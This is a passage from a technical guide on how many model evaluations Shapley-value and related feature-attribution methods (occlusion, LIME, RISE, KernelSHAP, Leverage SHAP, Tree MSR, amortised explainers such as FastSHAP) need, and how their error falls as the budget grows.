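where the first term in the denominator is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, and with every possible mask in the fit, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The formula gives the largest weights to masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. With 196 patches, a mask that keeps one patch has 194 times the weight of a mask that keeps two. For the completely empty and completely full masks the denominator is zero, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly.

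By default, SHAP uses 2d + 2,048 samples for KernelSHAP, which comes to 2,440 for the 196 patches. The cuML library from RAPIDS uses the same formula. With 11 features or fewer there are at most 2,048 masks, so the default is enough to cover them all. For the 12-feature census classifier, it allows 2,072 samples, about half of the 4,096 masks. The R function *kernelshap* has its own sampling scheme and computes exact values for up to 8 features.

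For images, SHAP's default l1_reg setting matters more than the number of samples. Since version 0.47.0, this default has made KernelSHAP keep only the 10 most important features. On the photograph, the other 186 patches would get no score of their own, even after 2,440 evaluations. Setting l1_reg to "num_features(196)" keeps them all.

### What multiplies the count

Averaging over background samples is often the largest multiplier. If the method fills the removed patches from each of 100 other photographs in turn, instead of with grey, each mask takes 100 evaluations, and KernelSHAP's 2,440 masks take 244,000. SHAP's documentation describes the 2,440 as the number of times to "re-evaluate the model", but each re-evaluation runs the model on every row of background data.

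For larger problems, the same documentation suggests a single reference value or a small set of representative rows. RDocumentation's page on the R package recommends up to 500 background rows, and the package draws 200 if the user doesn't supply any. At 200 rows per mask, 2,440 masks would take 488,000 evaluations. According to the page, a single row is also acceptable where there is a natural "off" value, such as the blank background of a handwritten digit.

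Drawing one background row at random for each mask reduces the count to one evaluation per mask. This is right on average but adds noise to the scores. A trained surrogate model also takes only one run per mask.

Users also multiply the count when they repeat the whole procedure to see whether the scores change with different random masks. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times, which for ResNet50 means 24,000 evaluations per image. Their main quality measures hardly varied between runs, but those were averages over many images, and the map for a single image could vary more. They also found that some maps were noisy.

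Averaging the scores from the extra runs also gives a better estimate than any single run. Permutation sampling can provide a similar check without further queries, because each order yields a separate estimate and the spread across 12 orders gives a standard error.

If the model's outputs are random, running it 100 times per mask raises KernelSHAP's count from 2,440 to 244,000 evaluations, the same increase as from using 100 background samples. Repeating each mask 100 times for every background sample would take 24.4 million, but this is rarely necessary. When the value function is an average of the outputs, 100 runs on different background rows already average out much of the randomness.

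With occlusion, part of the noise can be reduced using fewer evaluations. All 196 scores depend on the same run of the intact image, so an error in that run affects every score. Averaging 100 runs of the intact image takes only 99 extra evaluations and nearly removes this shared error, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the runs of the covered images.

### What adds nothing

Explaining additional classes usually takes no extra queries. An image classifier returns probabilities for all its classes in one run, so the evaluations that explain "dog" can also explain "ball". By default, LIME explains the five most probable classes from the same 1,000 samples, and SHAP's KernelSHAP returns a set of scores for each output of the model.

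Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of why mapping more than one class is useful. ResNet50 detected both a bird and a person in a photograph of two birds, and in the map for "person", most of the evidence came from the bird on the left. The maps for "bird" and "person" could both come from the same 8,000 evaluations. The evaluations can't be shared this way if the interface returns a score only for the top class, because the second class will be missing from many of the replies.

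Batching doesn't change the number of model evaluations. LIME sends images to the classifier in batches of 10, so its 1,000 samples take 100 calls but still 1,000 evaluations.

SHAP's permutation method can skip an evaluation when removing a feature would leave the input unchanged, such as when an image patch is already the same grey that would replace it. This is common in tables with many zeros when the background value is also zero.

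### Fewer, larger features

The user can often choose how many features to explain. If each of the photograph's 50,176 pixels were a feature, occlusion would take 50,177 evaluations, 12 sampled orders would take 602,113, and KernelSHAP would take 102,400 by default. Grouping the pixels into 196 patches reduces these counts to 197, 2,353 and 2,440.

Larger patches reduce the number of evaluations less for KernelSHAP than for occlusion or sampled orders. With 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide, occlusion takes 50 evaluations and 12 sampled orders take 589. KernelSHAP's default falls only to 2,146, because 2,048 of its samples don't depend on the number of features. Users still benefit because KernelSHAP takes about 44 samples per patch instead of 12, and they can also set a lower total.

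Grouping gives each group a single score, which can't show differences within the group. If a patch contains part of the dog's ear and part of the sky, and one raises the probability while the other lowers it, the patch's score may be close to zero.

Merging features can also change how credit is shared between groups. Suppose the output rises by 0.3 only when three particular patches are all visible. As separate features, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.1. If the user merges two of them, only two features remain, and each gets 0.15. The unmerged patch gains 0.05 even though the model hasn't changed.

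For text, the natural groups are sentences or paragraphs. Occluding a 2,000-word contract one word at a time takes 2,001 evaluations, while occluding its 100 sentences one at a time takes 101. If the answer depends on the word "not" in clause 14, the sentence scores can identify the clause but not the word.

By default, LIME treats all occurrences of a word in a text as one feature and removes them together, which hides cases where the word matters in one place and not in another. The documentation recommends turning this option off for models that use word order, which includes all modern language models. LIME then treats each position as a separate feature and replaces hidden words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ".

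In tabular data, grouping features sometimes produces a more sensible explanation and also needs fewer model evaluations. Many models represent a category such as occupation as a series of yes-or-no columns, one for each job. Removing these columns separately can create a person with two occupations or none, so it is better to remove them together.

More queries can't fix poorly chosen groups. If a superpixel covers half the dog and half the sofa, LIME will score them together however many samples it takes. Rashid and colleagues choose the regions as their method runs. It splits the whole image in two, then repeatedly splits the region with the largest score. Each split takes two evaluations, and they tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000. SHAP has a similar method that always cuts rectangles in half, while Rashid and colleagues follow the colours and shapes in the image so that finding an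 object takes fewer splits.

Splitting every region would take far more evaluations. The method has to score each half both with and without the other half, so each level of splitting produces four times as many cases as the one before. Eight levels give 256 regions and take on the order of 4^8, or about 65,000, evaluations. The method therefore relies on the important parts of the image being in a few places to keep the number of evaluations low. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value in which features arrive in groups, so they can differ from ordinary Shapley values for the same pixels.

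### Estimating your own count

To estimate the total for one explanation, find the number of masks and multiply:

$$\text{evaluations} \approx \text{masks} \times \text{background samples} \times \text{runs per input} \times \text{repetitions}$$

Any factor that doesn't apply is 1. The result is slightly too high for methods that include the complete input, because that input needs no background samples. The last column of the table uses 100 background rows and the online news dataset from earlier, which has 60 features. The background rows don't increase LIME's count, because for tabular data it draws one new set of values per sample.

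| Method | Masks for d features | Usual setting | 196 patches, grey filling | 60 columns, 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | d + 1 | One region at a time | 197 | 6,100 |
| LIME | N | N = 1,000 for images, 5,000 for tables and text | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| RISE | N | N = 4,000 or 8,000 | 4,000 or 8,000 | For images only |
| Permutation sampling, one direction | md + 1 | m = 12 in Monteiro Paes and colleagues | 2,353 | 72,100 |
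| Permutation sampling, both directions | 2m(d + 1) | m = 10 in SHAP's older interface | 3,940 | 122,000 |
| KernelSHAP | 2d + 2,048 | SHAP's default | 2,440 | 216,800 |

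## Choosing a budget: how error falls as evaluations rise

A method's default settings fix the number of evaluations but don't guarantee a particular accuracy. When a method samples masks or orders at random, halving the error takes about four times as many evaluations. Better sampling can greatly reduce the error at a given budget, but it doesn't change that rate.

### Why halving the error takes four times as many evaluations

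In the three-feature census example, schooling contributes 0.3 if it is added before weekly hours and 0.5 if it is added after. The two cases are equally likely in a random order, so schooling's Shapley value is their average, 0.4, and an estimate from a single order is always off by 0.1.

Averaging over m random orders brings the estimate closer to 0.4. The variance of one order's result is 0.1², or 0.01. The variances of independent results add up, so the sum of m results has a variance of 0.01m. Dividing the sum by m to get the average divides its variance by m², which leaves 0.01/m. The standard error is the square root:

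$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With 25 orders, which take 76 evaluations by the earlier count of md + 1, the standard error is 0.02. With 100 orders, which take 301 evaluations, it is 0.01. Sampling is unnecessary when there are only eight masks, but the same rule holds for the 196 patches of the photograph, with each patch's own spread in place of 0.1. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many evaluations.

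Papers usually report the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores. Suppose an estimate gives schooling 0.42, hours 0.18 and month of birth 0. The squared errors add up to 0.0008 and the squared true scores to 0.2, so the relative squared error is 0.004. Its square root, about 6%, is easier to interpret as the size of the error relative to the scores. Squared error halves when the number of evaluations doubles, so a method that halves the relative squared error saves half the evaluations, not the three quarters it would save by halving the square root.

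A standard error describes typical accuracy. For a guarantee, *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (2022) gives a formula for the number of orders:

$$m \ge \frac{c^2 \ln(2/\beta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

Here α is the largest acceptable error in one feature's score, β is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and c is the width of the range of the feature's possible contributions. Schooling's contributions run from 0.3 to 0.5, so c is 0.2. You then need 738 orders to be 95% sure that the error is below 0.01, compared with about 384 if you rely on the standard error.

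The user has to know this range to apply the formula, and *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) notes the same condition for a similar bound. If the model outputs a probability and nothing more is known about it, the user can be certain only that one feature changes the output by between −1 and 1. This makes c equal to 2 and raises the requirement to about 74,000 orders. The formula is therefore useful when the contributions are known to fall within a narrow range, but otherwise it is better to measure their spread.

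*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) proposes stratified sampling, which samples each position in the order separately. Schooling always adds 0.3 when it arrives first and 0.5 when it arrives last, so each of those positions needs only one sample. Its contribution varies only in the middle position, which counts for a third of the average. Using the remaining samples there gives a standard error of about 0.033/√m, so the same accuracy takes about a ninth as many samples. However, this method samples each feature separately, whereas an ordinary random order gives a contribution for every feature.

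### When to stop

Running a method several times shows how much its scores vary, and the four-times rule then gives the budget needed:

1. Choose a tolerance, the largest error that wouldn't affect how you use the scores.
2. Run the method ten times, with a small budget and a different random seed each time.
3. For each feature, calculate the standard deviation of the ten scores and divide it by √10. This is the standard error of their average.
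4. Multiply the standard error by 2.26 to get a 95% margin of error. The usual multiplier is 1.96, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.
5. Stop if the largest margin is within the tolerance. Otherwise, multiply the number of evaluations used so far by (margin ÷ tolerance)² to get the new total.

Suppose you make ten two-way passes of permutation sampling over the photograph, which takes 3,940 evaluations. The scores of the least certain patch have a standard deviation of 0.012, so its margin is 0.0086. To bring the margin down to a tolerance of 0.004, you need 46 passes, or 18,124 evaluations, about 4.6 times as many. If that is too many, you can accept a wider margin or use fewer, larger patches.

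Calculating the final budget once is better than checking the margin after every pass. The margin sometimes looks small by luck, and someone who checks repeatedly is likely to stop then. With 196 patches, about ten of the 95% intervals will miss the true value, so a single surprising patch needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Comparing repeated runs doesn't detect an error that every run shares. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP are biased when they use few masks, and averaging ten small runs doesn't remove the bias. A reasonable test for this bias is to double the budget of each run and check whether the averages change. For the final scores, one large run is usually better than the average of ten small ones, because each small run has to fit all 196 scores to very little data. Comparing runs also doesn't work for occlusion, which gives identical scores every time but may be far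 from the Shapley values.

Users who need only a ranking can often stop much earlier. In the census example, schooling's contribution is 0.4 larger than that of hours in half of the orders and equal to it in the other half. After m orders, the average difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.2/√m, so four orders are enough to put it two standard errors above zero. Estimating schooling's score to within 0.01 at the same confidence takes 400 orders. Bandit methods take advantage of this by sending more queries to the features whose ranks are still uncertain.

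### Pairing each mask with its opposite

Antithetic sampling chooses samples in pairs whose errors tend to cancel. The SHAP package does this when it goes through each feature order forwards and then in reverse. KernelSHAP's equivalent is paired sampling, which evaluates each mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the other removes.

To see why this works, subtract the output for each complement from the output for the mask:

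| Mask | Complement | Difference in output | Shapley values kept minus removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling, hours | Month of birth | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.6 |
| Schooling | Hours, month of birth | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Hours | Schooling, month of birth | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4 − 0 = −0.2 |

The last two columns match because the only interaction is between two features. That interaction is added to the paired difference if the mask keeps both features, subtracted if it removes both, and cancelled if it keeps only one. Giving each feature half of the interaction produces the same result in all three cases. KernelSHAP's additive formula can therefore fit the paired differences exactly when a model has only pairwise interactions.

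Real models also have interactions between three or more features, but pairing still helps. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that, for any model, paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same scores as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features, as long as there are enough masks to fit the larger regression.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared estimators on eight datasets for which they could calculate exact Shapley values. On the 12-feature census data with 120 evaluations, pairing masks reduced KernelSHAP's relative squared error from 0.0596 to 0.00635, about as much as using nine times as many unpaired masks would.

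Pairing can make some other estimators worse. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, studied estimators that average weighted outputs instead of fitting a regression. For these, pairing reduces the error if the product of a mask's output and its complement's output is positive on average. Probabilities always meet this condition because they are never negative, but log-odds may not. Pairing cancels whatever the two outputs have in common. If the complement's output is the mask's output with the sign reversed, there is nothing to cancel, and the second query gives no new information.

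### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes how often KernelSHAP samples masks of each size. With 196 patches, KernelSHAP draws masks that keep one patch about 49 times as often as masks that keep 98. Leverage SHAP chooses each size equally often, then draws a random mask of that size. It adjusts the regression weights to compensate, so the scores still approach the Shapley values as the budget grows.

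Leverage SHAP is named after leverage scores, which measure how much each row of data can influence a regression. Calculating them normally requires the whole table, which here has a row for nearly all of the 2^d masks. Musco and Witter proved that a mask's leverage score depends only on how many features it keeps, so the method can calculate the scores without building the table. It also samples masks in pairs, without repeats.

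The theoretical guarantee concerns how well the scores reproduce the model's outputs. For any list of scores x, define the total misfit as

$$F(x) = \sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i\Big)^2$$

where μ(S) is the KernelSHAP weight and the sum covers every mask except the empty and full ones. Among lists that add up to the right total, the Shapley values φ have the smallest misfit. Leverage SHAP's estimate φ̃ satisfies

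$$F(\tilde\phi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,F(\phi)$$

with probability 1 − δ, using on the order of d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) evaluations. If ε and δ are fixed, this grows as d log d, which is where the method's reputation for needing "n log n" evaluations comes from.

This doesn't directly limit how far each score is from the truth. Musco and Witter get such a limit using γ, the ratio of the variation in the outputs that additive scores can't explain to the variation they can. The relative squared error is then at most εγ. In the three-feature example, F(φ) is 0.0067 and γ is 0.25. With ε at 0.1, the relative squared error is at most 0.025, which corresponds to an error of about 16% of the size of the scores. A model without interactions has a γ of zero, so its scores are exact. Across 100 runs on the census data, each explaining a randomly chosen record, the median γ was 0.4.

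The guarantee is also consistent with the four-times rule. Halving ε doubles the d/(εδ) term, so the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, as it is for ordinary sampling. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so users can't calculate from it how many evaluations 196 patches need. The proof also doesn't strictly cover the released software, which fixes the number of masks of each size instead of drawing it at random.

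The table shows the square root of the mean relative squared error that Musco and Witter measured with ten evaluations per feature. The second dataset is about crime in different communities.

| Method | Census data, 12 features, 120 evaluations | Crime data, 101 features, 1,010 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP without pairing | 24% | 34% |
| KernelSHAP with pairing | 8% | 16% |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | 10% | 15% |
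| Permutation sampling in the SHAP package | 11% | 17% |
| Leverage SHAP without pairing | 21% | 26% |
| Leverage SHAP | 6% | 12% |

Leverage SHAP without pairing does much worse than KernelSHAP with pairing, so pairing matters more than the choice of mask sizes and is the better first addition to a custom estimator.

Averaged over all the datasets and budgets, Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP, which already uses pairing and avoids repeats. Much of this difference comes from the datasets with fewer features. On the 8-feature housing data, Leverage SHAP's squared error was as low as 5% of KernelSHAP's, but on the four datasets with the most features it averaged about 65%. KernelSHAP would need roughly one and a half times as many evaluations to match Leverage SHAP on those four. The two methods also had similar errors when Musco and Witter added a lot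 of noise to the outputs, so someone estimating probabilities from sampled text may gain little by switching to Leverage SHAP.

### Fitting trees or interactions first

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both approximate the target model with an additive formula. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use a more flexible approximation and then correct its mistakes. Shapley values add when value functions add, so for any approximation f,

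$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

Tree MSR fits decision trees to the outputs on the sampled masks. It computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, without further queries to the target, then uses the sampled outputs to estimate the correction φ(v − f). If the trees fit well, the correction and its sampling error are both small.

Tree MSR divides the masks into ten groups. It trains the trees on nine, estimates the correction from the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. The final average is unbiased. Estimating the correction from the same masks used for training would make it too small. Training once on all the masks uses the same number of queries and is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large.

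At 40 evaluations per feature, Witter and colleagues report these averages over eight datasets:

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

For the photograph, 40 evaluations per feature would total 7,840 evaluations, about three times KernelSHAP's default. Tree MSR's advantage varies a lot between datasets. Its squared error was about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the census data, almost the same on synthetic data with independent features, and higher on the real-estate data. With only a few evaluations per feature, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP because the trees have too little data.

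The tests with 30 or more features used random forests as the target models because their exact Shapley values are available. Decision trees approximate random forests well, so the results may be too optimistic for other models. The census result is more convincing because that target was a neural network. Fumagalli and colleagues found that the method did poorly on one synthetic problem with 60 features.

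Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP fits interactions directly by adding terms for groups of features to KernelSHAP's regression. It then divides each group's coefficient equally among the group's members. In the census example, the coefficients would be 0.3 for schooling, 0.1 for hours and 0.2 for the two together. Splitting the 0.2 equally gives Shapley values of 0.4 for schooling and 0.2 for hours.

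The regression needs more evaluations than it has terms. With 12 features there are 12 single terms and 66 pairs, so fitting all the pairs takes more than 78 evaluations. With 196 patches there are 19,110 pairs, so it takes more than 19,306. Paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores and can start from d + 1 evaluations, so the extra evaluations bring no benefit.

PolySHAP therefore becomes useful only when it includes groups of three features. Fitting all such groups takes more than 298 evaluations for 12 features, which is feasible, but more than 1.25 million for 196 patches. Fumagalli and colleagues tested 15 problems with budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations. Including all groups of three gave the best results on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 features or more, they could include only a few of these groups, and the gains were modest. For images, they used 9, 14 or 16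 large regions. A user with 196 patches would similarly have to merge them.

SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid fitting every possible interaction by assuming that only a few matter. In the census example, four of the eight possible terms reproduce every output: a constant, one term each for schooling and hours, and one for their interaction. If a large model is similarly simple, these methods need to find the few important terms without testing all the others. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the outputs on masked inputs, as Tree MSR does, but then keeps only the most influential terms of the fitted function. It has no correction step, so the scores omit any interaction it misses, however large the budget.

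ProxySPEX does better than KernelSHAP when there are fewer than about five evaluations per feature (980 in total for the photograph). Fumagalli and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable above that level, while Witter and colleagues say KernelSHAP is more accurate. Either way, ProxySPEX is mainly worth trying when only a few queries per feature are practical.

### What every query-based method must spend

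Without assumptions about the model, computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating it on every mask, as *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) states. Every feature's score depends on the model's output for each mask, and the output for a skipped mask could be anything.

Approximating every score to within a fixed percentage can take just as many evaluations. Musco and Witter give the example of a value function that is zero either for every mask or for all but one. The scores are all zero only in the first case, so a method has to determine whether the exception exists. With 12 features, a method that has evaluated half of the 4,096 masks still has an even chance of having missed it.

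Missing the exceptional mask may not matter in practice. If that mask keeps six of the 12 features and has an output of 1, it changes each score by only 1/5,544, or about 0.0002. This is why sampling methods are designed for a small absolute error, such as 0.01, rather than a small percentage error in every score. At that error, a score of 0.0002 may be indistinguishable from zero.

Some problems rule out such tiny nonzero scores. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) discusses scores for how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer. For a large class of queries, every score is either zero or above a known minimum, so a small enough absolute error also gives a small percentage error. Neural networks have no such minimum in general.

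Bounds on absolute error can still be far above what users spend in practice. Li and colleagues prove that, for outputs between −C and C, their estimator keeps the combined error of all the scores (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) below ε with probability 1 − δ if it uses

$$\frac{4dD^*C^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

evaluations. For Shapley values with 196 features, the constant D* is about 8.6. Being 95% sure of a combined error below 0.1 then takes about 2.5 million evaluations when the outputs are probabilities. Subtracting 0.5 from every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged but halves C, which reduces the figure to about 620,000. Their Adalina algorithm makes a more refined adjustment of this kind while it samples. These figures are enough for the worst possible model, so they don't show that every method needs that many, or that an ordinary classifier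 does.

Musco and Witter cite a result for regression methods that comes closer to a true minimum. In the worst case, fitting a linear model with d coefficients to within a factor of 1 + ε of the best fit takes on the order of d/ε observations, and Leverage SHAP is within a logarithmic factor of this. But the result covers linear regression in general, and a better method might exploit the special structure of the Shapley regression.

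Assumptions about interactions can reduce the number of evaluations far more than better sampling can:

| Assumption about the model | Evaluations for exact Shapley values | 12 features | 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | d + 1 | 13 | 197 |
| Interactions only between pairs | 2(d + 1), one order forwards and in reverse | 26 | 394 |
| Interactions between at most three features | More than the number of single features, pairs and groups of three | Over 298 | Over 1.25 million |
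| None | 2^d | 4,096 | About 10^59 |

Explaining even a model without interactions takes d + 1 evaluations, because there are d unknown scores and one unknown base value. With fewer, more than one set of scores would fit all the outputs equally well. A method can use fewer only if it also assumes that most features have no effect, or has information from outside the queries, such as the structure of a decision tree.

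Users can test an assumption about interactions by fitting the formula it implies to the masks they have already run, predicting the model's outputs for perhaps 100 new random masks, and then running those masks to compare. If an additive formula predicts the new outputs well, a small budget is probably enough. If it doesn't, users can try adding pairwise terms or fitting trees. The new outputs can also go into the final estimate, so the test wastes few queries.

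## Training an explainer: the methods and what each needs from the model

An amortised explainer, usually a neural network, can replace querying because similar inputs tend to have similar attributions. For example, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* that emotional words matter across texts in sentiment classification.

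The explainer network can learn from fully computed attributions, from rough estimates of them, or directly from the target model's outputs on masked inputs. None of these methods needs the target's gradients or weights, but they require from one to several thousand target queries per training input.

### Fitting finished attributions

The most direct method is to compute attributions for a training set by querying, then train a network to reproduce them. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, do this with a form of occlusion that uses a loss function to measure how far each output is from the correct answer. A feature's importance is its share of the total increase in loss:

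$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j}, \qquad \Delta_i = \text{loss without feature } i - \text{loss with all features}$$

Suppose the person in the three-feature census example earns more than $50,000. A common loss for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Here the loss is 0.22 for the complete record, 1.20 without schooling, 0.69 without weekly hours, and 0.22 without month of birth. The increases are 0.98, 0.47 and 0. Dividing each by their total gives schooling 68% of the importance, weekly hours 32% and month of birth none.

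These shares don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the model's output. They also depend on the correct answer. If the same person in fact earned less than $50,000, schooling and hours would both make the prediction worse, with changes in loss of −1.25 and −0.92. The formula would still give them shares of 58% and 42%, because the minus signs cancel. If some features improve the prediction and others make it worse, the formula can produce shares below 0 or above 1. The explainer can't reproduce those, because its last layer makes its outputs positive and sum to one.

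CXPlain takes N(d + 1) target evaluations for N training inputs with d features. Schwab and Karlen divided each photograph into 196 patches, so each one took 197 evaluations, and 10,000 photographs would take 1.97 million. The method needs correct answers only for training. A developer who has the correct answer for an input can compute its shares directly, so the explainer is for inputs whose answer isn't known yet.

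The target can be any kind of model. In one test, it was a random forest that classified short messages as positive or negative, with a training set of 60,000 messages. The explainer's design matters more than the type of target. On handwritten digits, a U-net, a network designed to label regions of an image, gave significantly more accurate explanations than a general-purpose network.

Schwab and Karlen also estimate how uncertain each score is by training several explainers on random resamples of the training set and measuring how much their scores differ. On the digits, the spread across even five explainers correlated with the errors in ranking the most important pixels. This takes more training but no more target queries, because all the explainers can learn from the same precomputed shares.

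Yang and colleagues train an explainer, also described in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, on Shapley values for two text classifiers. One classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the other judges whether one sentence follows from another. They first looked for a method that gave stable scores to train on. When they ran KernelSHAP twice on the same review with different random masks, the two rankings of the words had an average correlation of 0.16 with 200 masks and 0.63 with 8,000. Permutation sampling with 25 random orders reached 0.84, so they used that. It takes about 2,500 evaluations for a review of 100 tokens.

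They computed these scores for 25,000 reviews and took another 9,815 sets of scores, for the sentence pairs, from a public collection. In both cases they trained on 80% of the examples. About 5,000 training reviews were enough for good results. Computing the scores for that many reviews would take 12.5 million evaluations if each review had 100 tokens. The explainer is a BERT language model with an extra layer that turns its representation of each token into one score. Training minimises the squared difference between these scores and the precomputed ones. The scores are signed, so they show which words count against the predicted label.

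The table shows how well each method's ranking of the words correlated with the ranking from 25 orders:

| Method | Reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 25 orders, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 |

On reviews, the explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks. On sentence pairs, where it had fewer training examples, it was only a little better than KernelSHAP with 200 masks.

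A trained explainer always gives the same text the same scores, but retraining the explainer changes them. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.76 between the rankings from explainers trained on the same data with different random seeds. When each explainer was trained on its own random tenth of the data, the correlation fell to between 0.40 and 0.45.

Further queries can also refine the explainer's scores. Adding two sampled orders to the prediction raised the correlation on reviews to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone. With five orders, the correlation was 0.71 with the prediction and 0.69 without it, so the prediction helped little. The published algorithm adds the prediction to the credits from m orders but divides by m, which makes the scores too large, by about a fifth when m is five. Dividing by m + 1 corrects the scale and leaves the ranking unchanged.

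### Fitting cheap, noisy attributions

Training labels can be much less accurate than those from 25 orders. Covert and colleagues show that a network can learn accurate attributions from very rough labels, provided the errors average out. They call this stochastic amortization.

In the census example, a single random order gives schooling a score of either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability, and its Shapley value is 0.4. Suppose the training set contains many people like this one, each with a label from one random order. If the explainer predicts p for all of them, its average squared difference from the labels is

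$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p-0.3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-0.5)^2 = (p-0.4)^2 + 0.01$$

The 0.01 is the variance of the labels, which the explainer can't change. The best prediction is therefore 0.4, the exact Shapley value, even though no training label has that value.

An explainer learns to reproduce label errors that don't average out. If the labels came from occlusion, every one would be 0.5. The explainer would learn to predict 0.5, which matches its labels perfectly but is wrong by 0.1.

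Covert and colleagues prove a bound that separates these two kinds of error. Let L be the explainer's average squared error against the true attributions and L̃ its average squared difference from the labels. N is the variance of the labels, and B is their squared bias, meaning the squared distance between the average label for an input and its true attribution. Then

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde L - N}-\sqrt{B}\Big)^2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \Big(\sqrt{\tilde L - N}+\sqrt{B}\Big)^2$$

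If the labels are unbiased, B is zero and L equals L̃ − N. Since N is fixed, reducing the difference from the noisy labels reduces the true error by the same amount. If the labels are biased, even an explainer that learns the average label perfectly has an error of B. For example, if an explainer's predictions are typically 0.02 from the average label and the bias is 0.1, the typical error is between 0.08 and 0.12. Further training can reduce only the 0.02 gap, not the bias.

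Yang and colleagues report that their review explainer's squared error is far below the variance of its test labels. No explainer can predict random errors in new labels, so the two figures are probably on different scales. The rank correlations are therefore a better guide.

Unbiased noise does slow training. Covert and colleagues prove this for a linear explainer trained by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each based on one labelled example. After T adjustments, the expected error with unbiased labels is at most

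$$\frac{C\,(N_q + K)}{T+1}$$

where C and K don't depend on the noise, and N_q is the variance of the labels, with more weight on inputs with large values. Doubling the variance at most doubles the number of adjustments needed for the same guarantee. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though Covert and colleagues expect noise to slow them too, and they warn that very noisy labels could make training fail.

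The tests used photographs divided into 196 patches, with labels from KernelSHAP. Even with 512 masks per label, the fewest tested and less than three per patch, the explainer's predictions were much more accurate than the labels it had learned from. With 512 or more masks per label, its errors were similar to those from running KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 masks on each photograph. The errors were measured against KernelSHAP scores from a million masks, which took too much computation to produce for more than 100 photographs.

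KernelSHAP is slightly biased, but its bias shrinks as the number of masks grows, and 512 masks were evidently enough here. Labels from permutation sampling, which is unbiased, gave similar results. The third method, SGD-Shapley, has a non-negligible bias. Its scores often had the lowest squared error of the three, but explainers trained on them did poorly, so a small error on each input is not enough to make a method suitable for producing labels.

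LIME scores and Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but give every mask equal weight, were harder to learn. Both varied a lot in size between photographs. The explainers' estimates were still more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

A network trained repeatedly on the same labels may memorise their noise. Covert and colleagues guard against this by independently estimating labels for a separate set of inputs and keeping the version of the explainer that fits those labels best. These validation labels require additional queries to the target model.

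It isn't clear how to divide a fixed number of queries between labels. The 125,000 orders that produce careful labels for 5,000 reviews could instead produce one-order labels for 125,000 reviews. The theory suggests the second option can work, and more varied reviews should help the explainer with unusual ones. Covert and colleagues leave this comparison to future work and say it is hard to predict how many queries a given accuracy will require.

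### FastSHAP: training without attribution labels

FastSHAP uses the same criterion as KernelSHAP, but instead of fitting the scores for one input at a time, it trains a network that has to produce good scores for every input. Jethani and colleagues train the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,S}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

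Here x is a training input, y is one of the target's classes, and v gives the value of a mask for that input and class. The explainer has weights θ and assigns feature i the score φ_i. The masks S are sampled with probability proportional to their KernelSHAP weights.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the explainer on a batch of training inputs to get scores for every class.
2. Correct the scores so that they add up to the difference between the values of the full and empty masks.
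3. Draw 32 to 64 masks for each input, in pairs of opposites, and find the value of each.
4. For each mask, compare the change in value from the empty mask with the sum of the kept features' scores, and square the difference.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the average squared difference.

Training stops when the loss on separate validation inputs no longer improves.

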